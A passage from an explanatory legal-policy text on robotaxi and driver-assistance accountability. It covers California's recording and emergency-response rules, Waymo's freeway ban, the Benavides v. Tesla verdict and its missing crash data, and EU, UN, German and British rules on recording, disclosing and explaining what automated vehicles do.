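All of this applies only if there is a collision. If a robotaxi runs a red light without hitting anything, Article 3.8 doesn't require the company to record the event or keep the recording. The DMV may ask for sensor data after a notice of noncompliance, but the company may have already deleted them. If an officer doesn't stop the car, she may take up to three days to send the notice, and the company may not know until then that anyone saw a violation.

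Companies record much more than the rule requires. Waymo's engineers could not have analysed the school-bus incidents otherwise, since none involved a collision. But the company chooses what to keep and for how long, and it might keep less if its data led to more penalties.

Even after a crash, the required record would often not contain enough to explain what the car did. Sensor data from Austin would show a bus with its stop arm out, but not necessarily that the car drove on because its software had calculated that the car was blocking the bus. The rule also sets a minimum only for how much must be recorded before the impact. When the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the movement that regulators most needed to know about came after the impact.

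The state could close the main gap by also requiring companies to keep the same 30 seconds of data, along with the software's version and the reason it logged for its action, whenever an officer issues a notice or the company's own monitoring flags a violation. A rule that covers only suspected violations is easier to defend than one that covers everything from every car, which would be expensive and would capture many passers-by.

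### Remote staff who speak for the car

Emergency crews can get an answer much faster than the DMV can. Since July 2026, a company that deploys Level 4 or 5 vehicles weighing less than about 4.5 tonnes has had to run a telephone line for these crews that staff answer within 30 seconds. The car must also have a two-way voice link that lets firefighters and police officers reach remote staff equally fast. Those staff must know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as directed, or let the crew move it.

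This comes closer than any external display to replacing the conversation an officer would have with a driver. A firefighter whose way is blocked can ask why the car has stopped and whether it is about to move, and can then tell a staff member to move it. Often she needs only the last of these, because the reason can wait if the staff member can clear the road in ten seconds.

A human driver usually knows, at least roughly, why she braked, but remote staff see what the company's screens show them. Article 3.8 requires "situational awareness" but not access to the reasons for the software's decisions. Someone looking at a camera image of a stopped robotaxi and a fire engine might wrongly tell the crew that the car had stopped to give way. The agent in Michigan wrongly answered a much simpler question about what was visible at that moment. A careful staff member would separate what the system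 reports from what she infers from the image.

After a notice, the DMV can request audio and video from the start of a traffic stop to the end of the officer's dealings with the car. If the company has kept the audio, the recording can show whether the company gave the same reason at the roadside as it gave the DMV.

Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area by sending the company an electronic message. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving it. Neither the official nor the company has to give an explanation, which is sensible in an emergency.

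The 30-second rule covers only emergency officials. Under these rules, a driver stuck behind a robotaxi or a parent at a school bus has no right to an answer.

### Waymo's cars leave the freeways

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The order became public on 17 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two incidents that led to it. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

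Neither incident caused a reported collision, so the recorder rule did not apply. The DMV could still act because it can restrict a permit immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", whether or not anyone has been hurt.

The department was also reacting to a pattern of similar incidents. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars entered construction zones, and it later reported more than a dozen of these incursions to federal regulators. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. At the time of the notice, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had temporarily restricted freeway driving. It returned to the freeways in late July, after what it described as software updates and other improvements. Just over three months later, three of its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

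Waymo's public response addressed how serious the incidents were, but did not explain why three cars entered the same closure or why the repairs made before July did not stop them. In a statement quoted in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a spokesperson said the "freeway construction zone encounters" involved no injuries or collisions, and promised to work with the DMV. The company also called the events "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports.

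The reason matters because different faults would need different repairs. The cars near Burlingame may have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and misread which lanes were closed. Or they may have relied on a map that did not show the closure. On Interstate 280, the software may have failed to recognise the patrol vehicles, or recognised them and treated them as slow traffic to overtake. Video from outside the cars cannot show which of these happened. Waymo may have told the DMV more than it told the public, and under Article 3.8 the department could have demanded that Waymo disclose all the contributing factors.

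Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. It continues to offer rides on ordinary streets in California.

To have the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. Article 3.8 requires the company to submit data describing how it has corrected the deficiencies. It could have asked for a hearing within five days of receiving the order, but the restriction would have stayed in force in the meantime.

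Explaining the cause will help Waymo only if the data support the explanation. The company could, for instance, run the new software on the recorded approach to the Burlingame closure, correct one fault at a time, and show which correction keeps the cars out. It would then need to show the same result at closures with different layouts, since a fix that works at one site may fail at another. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

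## A jury trial over a Tesla crash, and who must prove what the car did

California's DMV can order a company to name the causes of an incident, but a person injured by an automated vehicle has to sue and usually has to prove the cause herself. What she must prove depends on the kind of claim she brings.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A pedestrian who sues the driver who hit her has to show that a careful driver would have slowed down or stopped, and that this driver's carelessness caused her injuries. Much of the evidence is available to her. Witnesses may have seen the driver looking at his phone, and her lawyer can question him under oath.

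Product liability depends on whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. It is usually strict, so a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if its engineers were careful.

Florida courts use two tests for a defect, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without that design. Under both tests, courts judge the product by the technology available when the company made it.

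A pedestrian can easily testify that an empty car hit her without braking. To prove a defect, she may also need to know whether the software detected her, what it predicted she would do, and which other designs were possible. The manufacturer has the logs, the software and the test results. She could sue for negligence instead, but the proof that the company tested the car carelessly would be in the same files.

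### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in Miami, shows how hard such evidence can be to obtain. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and limited its speed to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car reached 62 mph.

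He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Autopilot was a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so McGee was still the driver. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road.

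McGee settled a separate claim with the victims (Fortune, 2025). Angulo and Benavides's family also sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads, it did not keep them attentive enough, and the car did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

### The missing snapshot

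After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video" of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding.

The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023, according to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla found camera footage and some logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, and when it found neither, it concluded that the car had never sent the file.

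The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Two months later, the two sides inspected them together. Tesla extracted more logs but again produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot from the computer data and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Five and a half years after the crash, Tesla admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

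The plaintiffs were fortunate that the police had kept the computers. An engineer not involved in the case, Philip Koopman, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard can hold data from the car's whole life, and that extracting it is possible but "super painful". Mike Nelson, a lawyer who spoke alongside him, described insurers selling wrecked cars whose parts ended up all over North America. If that had happened to McGee's car, the plaintiffs might never have shown that Tesla was wrong about the snapshot.

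The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom either to declare them the winners or to treat the alleged defect as proven. She refused both because she found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately, and because the plaintiffs now had the data, three months before the trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the file, and ordered it to pay the related costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

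In a separate case, a Florida state judge was harsher, finding that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders from 2023. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that, after those orders, the company handed over 123,000 pages of test documents in July 2025.

### What the data showed

By June 2025, neither side disputed that McGee's car had detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of any of them and did not use its emergency brakes. The plaintiffs said radar data showed the car had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds at 62 mph.

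Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed an alert, but the car gave no reason for the shutoff. The data were a record in the sense used earlier, so each side had to supply its own account of why the car had not braked. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control with his foot, and that no car in 2019 would have braked automatically for an object outside its lane. The plaintiffs blamed the design. They and Tesla also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes.

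The car's detection of a pedestrian does not prove a defect. A car that braked for every person standing beside a road would endanger the traffic behind it, and the Chamber makes a similar point about false alarms. A warning sound carries less risk than braking, and the car had also detected that the road was about to end.

Other data could support either side. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. This is strong evidence that he was a careless driver. It also supports the claim that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, because Tesla had recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of it.

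### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.5 million, which implies that the jury put the total harm at roughly $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter similar conduct.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

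The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve any punitive damages. Tesla's fallback position is that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages it has to pay, or about $127 million.

Tesla also objects to how the plaintiffs used the missing snapshot. An accident reconstruction expert told jurors that the company had deleted data after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). Tesla replies that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. It adds that the judge let the plaintiffs argue in closing that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt", although before the trial she had found no bad faith.

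Tesla has a good point about the design claim, because losing track of a file years after building a car does not make the car more dangerous. Hiding the file could suggest that the company expected it to reveal a defect, but a bad search is only weak evidence of that.

It is unclear how much this argument affected the jury. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press she thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Koopman and Nelson instead pointed to Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads, weak driver monitoring and Tesla's marketing.

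Many similar claims never reach a jury. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla settled a claim over a 2023 crash into a parked fire engine. A settlement can compensate a family, but the public gets no court finding on why the car crashed.

### Why a robotaxi case would be different

The verdict does not show how a jury would divide fault after a robotaxi crash. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the human driver, and a robotaxi has no human driver. The claims about monitoring the driver and about Tesla overstating what Autopilot could do would mostly be irrelevant too. Jurors would have to consider whether the software drove safely enough, possibly by comparing it with a careful human or with another company's software.

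Proving what happened could be harder after a robotaxi crash. McGee admitted within minutes that he had not been looking, and he later testified about what he expected Autopilot to do. Without a driver's account like this, the injured person would depend even more on the kind of data that Tesla failed to find.

But Benavides and Angulo, like pedestrians hit by a robotaxi, were outside the car and had never agreed to its terms of use. Koopman thinks this may have contributed to the size of the award.

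### The EU's rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so a claim can concern the driving software as well as the brakes. As in Florida, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps her in two ways.

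The first is disclosure under Article 9. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court can also require the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable" form if the cost and effort are proportionate. The directive's introductory text adds that the company may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it already has. A court could order a readable timeline in place of thousands of coded log entries, though this is not quite a duty to explain the car's decision.

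The second is a set of presumptions in Article 10. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

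For complicated products, the court also presumes the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The introductory text mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and says that the claimant can show the difficulty without having to explain how an AI system works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so they are milder than the ruling that Angulo and Benavides's family requested, which would have stopped Tesla from disputing the defect. They may also be easier to obtain, because Article 10 does not mention the manufacturer's intentions, whereas Judge Bloom looked for bad faith. European courts will have to decide whether a careless search counts as a failure to disclose, particularly if the evidence turns up before the trial.

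The directive works through national law, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025, but it is uncertain how many countries will meet the deadline. A delay would matter to claimants, because an individual generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they might not be able to create a presumption that their own statutes lack.

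### A cyclist hit by an automated car

Suppose an empty automated car, first sold in 2027, hits a cyclist at a junction at 30 km/h. No one else saw the crash, and the cyclist remembers only that the car did not slow down. Her country has written the directive into national law. She gives the court her medical records, photographs of the damage and her own account, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose its data.

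In one version, the manufacturer supplies the data with a faithful explanation. The software detected the cyclist three seconds before impact but misclassified her as a road sign, so it predicted that she would stay still. The car was then 25 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h, and could have stopped within about 5 metres by braking hard. When her expert reruns the software with the correct classification, the car stops. She can identify the defect and prove that it caused the crash, without relying on any presumption.

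The explanation could also defeat her claim. Suppose the data show that she rode out from behind a lorry half a second before impact. The car would have covered about 4 metres in that time, so it could not have stopped even if it had braked at once. She could still argue that it should have slowed down because the lorry blocked its view, but that is a different claim, about the car's design. With a usable explanation, she would learn this before she spent years pursuing the wrong claim.

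In another version, the manufacturer sends files that only its own engineers can read. The court can order a clearer presentation. If she still can't prove what went wrong, she can rely on the presumption for complicated products, but only if she shows that a defect is likely. Video of her crossing in plain view might be enough, though her word alone that she was visible might not.

If the manufacturer discloses nothing, the court presumes a defect. She could still have trouble proving causation, because the usual presumption depends on whether her injuries are typical of "the defect in question", and nobody has identified the defect. She could argue that failing to brake for cyclists typically injures cyclists, or try to use the presumption for complicated products again.

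The cyclist may be able to get her medical bills paid without proving a defect. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, even when the keeper is not at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can then take over her claim against the manufacturer. It would have to prove the defect, but it has more money and better access to experts than she does.

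In Florida, she could demand the same data before trial but would have none of these presumptions. If the company wrongly reported that it had no data, she would need access to the car's computer and an expert who could read it, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did.

### Trade secrets and selective readings

Manufacturers object that disclosure can expose trade secrets. Detailed logs and software may show competitors how a car classifies objects or chooses between manoeuvres. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts must consider the company's legitimate interest in secrecy. They can restrict access to certain documents, hold parts of a hearing in private and remove confidential passages from the published judgment.

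These measures let the cyclist's expert examine the software without giving it to a competitor. But other victims may then learn nothing from the case. Even Judge Bloom's order about the missing snapshot was originally sealed, though it is now public.

Manufacturers also worry that claimants will choose whichever data look worst. A lawyer could show jurors the moment the car detected a pedestrian but leave out that it also detected dozens of other people who were in no danger. The company could likewise disclose only the seconds in which its car behaved well.

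The best protection is for both sides to have a complete copy of the data and the tools to read it. In *Benavides*, a joint inspection was not enough, because Tesla's engineers and the plaintiffs' experts got different results from the same car. The directive also lets a manufacturer request evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. For instance, it could request the cyclist's helmet-camera footage to test her account. The manufacturer's experts can then explain what a log entry means, and the cyclist's experts can challenge that explanation.

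Another objection is that large awards discourage innovation. The Chamber argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others that were not standard in 2019. This argument concerns what counts as a defect and how much a company should pay. It is a weak reason to withhold crash data, because a manufacturer needs the data to show that its design was reasonable.

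The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence that the manufacturer has, but does not require the car to record anything. If the software never stored how it classified the cyclist, a court order cannot recover that data. Whether the data exist depends on separate laws about what vehicles must record.

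## What European, UN and British law requires a vehicle to record, disclose or explain

A law can require a company to record what its vehicle did, disclose that record, or explain why the vehicle did it. In the earlier example, a taxi braked because its software mistook a bin bag for a person. A duty to record might have produced a log entry with the time of braking, and a duty to disclose would have required the company to give that entry to an investigator. Only a duty to explain would have required the company to state that the software had made a mistake.

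Article 86 of the EU's AI Act doesn't extend to driving, although people often assume that the Act or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a duty to explain. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people must always have a right to meaningful explanations of AI decisions that affect them individually, and it points to Article 86. A car that fails to brake for a cyclist certainly affects her, but BEUC's examples are about matters such as credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

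### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a car.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the AI systems listed in Annex III. A person can demand an explanation when an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that affects her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Driving a car is not on the list, so although Article 86 mentions health and safety, it does not entitle crash victims to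 an explanation of an automated vehicle's driving decisions.

Annex III mentions road traffic under critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this means systems used by road authorities and operators of traffic systems that a member state has officially identified as critical. The Commission's examples include software that adjusts traffic lights to the flow of traffic, but not software that drives a car. Article 86 also excludes critical infrastructure, so even a driver held up by badly controlled traffic lights could not use that article.

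### How the AI Act treats vehicles

Cars come under the Act by the other route, as regulated products. In the EU, an authority must approve motor vehicles against safety and environmental rules before they go on sale, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *AI Act and the auto sector*. The regulations behind this "type approval" are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and these don't include Article 13 (on transparency) or Article 86.

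The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives lane assistance as an example of software that may be a safety component, because a fault could steer the car into a collision. The case is even stronger for software that does all the driving. The Act can therefore class such software as high-risk yet exempt it from nearly all the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

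The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It did not create the exemption for vehicles, which was in the original Act, and it did not end it. It made three changes that matter here:

- Member states may now allow road tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, under a new Article 60a.
- Software used only for convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Driving software fails that test for exclusion, so the change makes little difference to it.
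- The main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

Article 13 could still affect vehicles indirectly. Under Article 109, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 13, "into account" when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. According to the Omnibus's introductory text, the Section B laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it would not be included.

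Even if vehicle law copied Article 13 in full, pedestrians would benefit little, because the article requires a system's provider to inform the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The provider must give the deployer enough information to interpret the system's output, including how to read its logs where relevant and, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. If a manufacturer sold robotaxis to a taxi company, the company's staff would get these instructions. They might then tell a firefighter more accurately why a taxi was blocking the road, but Article 13 would not entitle the firefighter to an answer.

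### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers personal data of every kind. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

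Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes the kind of decision described in Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in the regulation's introductory text, which is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about how much Article 15 required.

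The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her finances as too weak. The firm that ran the check told her little about how it had worked, citing trade secrecy.

The Court held that she could require the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs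 the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

This is close to a legal duty to give a faithful explanation. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that played no part in the result, such as the ambulance in the bin bag example. The suggestion about different data resembles the last part of a full explanation, which is what would have changed the action. A car company held to this standard would have to say more than "The vehicle braked for safety reasons".

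### Whether a braking car decides something about a pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi brakes late and stops a few centimetres from a pedestrian, who asks the company why. To rely on the ruling, she first has to show that the software used her personal data. Video in which somebody could recognise her probably counts as personal data, even if the company doesn't know her name, but a few dozen lidar points in the shape of a person probably don't.

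She then has to show that the braking was an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers. The software alone commanded it. The GDPR's definition of "profiling" also helps her, because it includes using personal data to predict someone's "location or movements". That is much like what the prediction software does when it estimates whether she will step off the kerb.

She would have difficulty showing that the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on her, as Article 22 requires. Braking does not change her legal position, and a near miss that leaves her unhurt is little like the regulation's own examples, an automatic refusal of credit and automated recruitment. If the car had hit her, the effect would have been far more serious than losing a phone contract, and a court might accept that it was significant enough. The company could reply that the software did not assess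 her as an individual, because it would have treated anyone in the same place and moving in the same way alike. That is a good reply, because Article 22 is mainly there to protect people from being judged by a computer on their personal characteristics, which a planner that avoids obstacles does not do. But C-203/22 was about credit scoring, and it does not settle how Article 22 applies to driving.

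The driver behind the robotaxi has an even weaker claim, since the braking probably did not depend on any data about her. A passenger might have a stronger claim about a decision unrelated to driving. If the company's software suspended his account because a camera in the car had supposedly caught him smoking, his position would be much like that of the woman refused a phone contract. He could have a stronger right to an explanation of the suspension than a pedestrian hit by one of the company's cars has to an explanation of the collision.

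The pedestrian can more easily get a record. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which could include the car's video of her. She would have to tell the company when and where the incident happened, and ask before it deleted the footage. The company might have to blur other people. The video could show that the car braked late, but not whether the software had failed to detect her or had predicted that she would stay on the kerb.

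Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR. Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions in 2025, but they still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so a pedestrian in London would face the same problem.

### What an automated vehicle in the EU has to record

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), on general vehicle safety, requires automated vehicles to have event data recorders and systems that give safety information to other road users. Regulation 2022/1426, which the Commission adopted in August 2022, sets out the details for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and robotaxis that operate in a defined area.

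Regulation 2022/1426 has a list of events that the driving system must record. Most of them have a counterpart in the cases already described:

| Event | What it would have captured |
|---|---|
| System switched on or off | Whether software or a human was driving |
| Request to remote staff, and their input | The question about the school bus in Austin, and the reply from Michigan |
| Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre | Hard braking for the bin bag |
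| Detected collision | The Cruise robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian |
| Start of a manoeuvre to reach a safe stop, and the stop itself | The Cruise robotaxi pulling over with the pedestrian underneath |
| Failure of the driving system or the vehicle | A brake fault |
| Lane change or intended lane crossing, in some cases | Crossing the solid line to pass the broken-down van |

Each entry needs a date and a time. The "reason for the occurrence", the one item that looks like an explanation, is required only "as appropriate".

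An older UN rule, Regulation 157, uses the same phrase in its recording requirements for Level 3 cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. When the system switches off, the car records whether the driver pressed the button, steered or braked. When the system asks the driver to take over, the car records whether the cause was a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, an unplanned event or a system failure. The recorded reasons are labels from a fixed list, and they mostly describe who or what ended automated driving. The list contains no causes for the start of an emergency manoeuvre.

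In the bin bag case, the vehicle would therefore record when the emergency manoeuvre began, but not how the software had classified the bag or whether it was wrong. In Austin, the entry would show that remote staff had replied, but the regulation doesn't require a record of why the agent thought the bus had no active signals. The Tempe investigators learned most from the software's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg, and the European list doesn't include classifications either.

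The recorder might make no entry when a car runs a red light without braking hard or hitting anything, or when a robotaxi comes to an ordinary stop at a green light and stays there. California's recorder rule has a similar gap because it depends on a collision.

Still, a short list makes it easier for investigators to compare vehicles from different manufacturers and for the data to survive a severe crash. A rule that required reasons would also be hard to write for a neural network, since the manufacturer may not know why the network made a decision. It would be easier to require facts that could help somebody work out the reason, such as which objects the software detected, how it classified them and which path it predicted for each.

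When an automated vehicle is stopping because it cannot continue safely, it must signal this to other road users, for example with hazard lights. The signal warns drivers behind, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a broken sensor or a collapsed passenger.

### Who can obtain the recorded data

Under Regulation 2022/1426, other EU and national laws determine who can access the data. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the vehicle, and the authority can act on them, but the regulation gives victims no right to the report.

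The general safety regulation is even more restrictive about ordinary crash recorders. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, including work on vehicle approvals, and the recorder must not store information that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner. These limits protect drivers from surveillance, but they also make it harder for an injured person to use the data to prove who caused her injuries.

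Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further. Under section 1g, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store 13 kinds of data in certain situations, including accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves and interventions by remote staff. The data include the vehicle's position, speed and software version, and commands sent to it from outside. An injured person can demand the data from the keeper if she needs them for a claim over an accident involving the vehicle.

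That makes the German rule unusually useful to other road users. A cyclist could ask the robotaxi company for the data directly, whereas under the EU's Product Liability Directive she would first have to persuade a court to order disclosure. The rule also covers near-accidents, so the data may exist even when nobody was hurt. But none of the 13 items is a reason for what the vehicle did, so she would still need an expert to work out why it didn't brake.

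### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. But the version that can bind European countries is still a draft.

The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the participating countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation yet, will not be bound on that date.

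A companion document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a different treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Countries must turn it into national rules before it affects manufacturers. Canada is expected to update its safety standards in the coming years (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A manufacturer will need a safety management system (a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks) and a "safety case". Writing about the companion document in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses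 no unreasonable risk, monitor vehicles in use and report problems. The regulation also contains specifications for data recording.

The safety case is a justification in the sense used earlier. In it, the manufacturer argues that the design is acceptable before the vehicle encounters any particular situation on the road. A good safety case might state how the software is meant to respond to a stopped school bus, so that investigators could compare the design with what the car did. It would have left them less to reconstruct in Tempe, where Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was part of the design. But the safety case goes to approval authorities, and it can't explain why a particular car departed from the design.

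### The British Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without human monitoring. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, then takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a licensed operator also has duties.

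Most of the Act's information duties are owed to the government. Regulations can require companies to collect and share data. Officials can send a company an "information notice" requiring information or documents, or an "interview notice" requiring an individual to answer questions. Police forces and local authorities can be made to report incidents. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds what it should have provided, can commit a crime, and a more serious offence applies if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

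These powers would have addressed the failures in San Francisco better than a recording rule. British officials could have demanded the details of the dragging that Cruise left out of its reports, and interviewed the engineer who had described it that night. An interview can also produce an explanation, because the official can ask why the car pulled over and follow up until the answer makes sense.

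The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Like the NTSB, they look for causes without assigning blame or liability. They can require people to provide evidence. They are separate from the officials who authorise vehicles, so they can criticise those officials' decisions if, for example, a weak safety assessment leads to a crash.

An injured person cannot send an information notice herself, but she may have less need of one than the plaintiffs in Florida did. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. She has to prove only that the vehicle caused the accident. As in Germany, the insurer can then pursue whoever was responsible, so the insurer, not the victim, has to work out why the software acted as it did.

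Regulations under the 2024 Act determine how long companies must keep the data. The Law Commissions, which advised the government on the legislation, recommended 39 months. Injured people in England and Wales usually have three years to sue, so that period would leave three months to trace data after a last-minute claim.

Little of this system is running yet. The government plans to have all of it running in the second half of 2027, and in 2026 it was still consulting on the safety principles. The Act sets out who will be able to ask questions, but much of what companies will have to record is undecided.

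### What each person can demand

Recording duties are mostly enforced by the authority that approves or authorises the vehicle. Rights to disclosure and explanation depend much more on who is asking:

| Who is asking | Disclosure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A copy of her personal data | Possibly, for a decision such as a suspended account |
| Other road user | A copy of her personal data; in Germany, vehicle data needed for a claim; elsewhere in the EU, evidence through a court | No clear right to one for a driving decision |
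| Crash investigator | Recorder data; in Britain, evidence the inspectors require | Answers from people whom British inspectors question |
| Regulator | Safety case, incident reports and, in Britain, replies to information notices | Answers to British interview notices |

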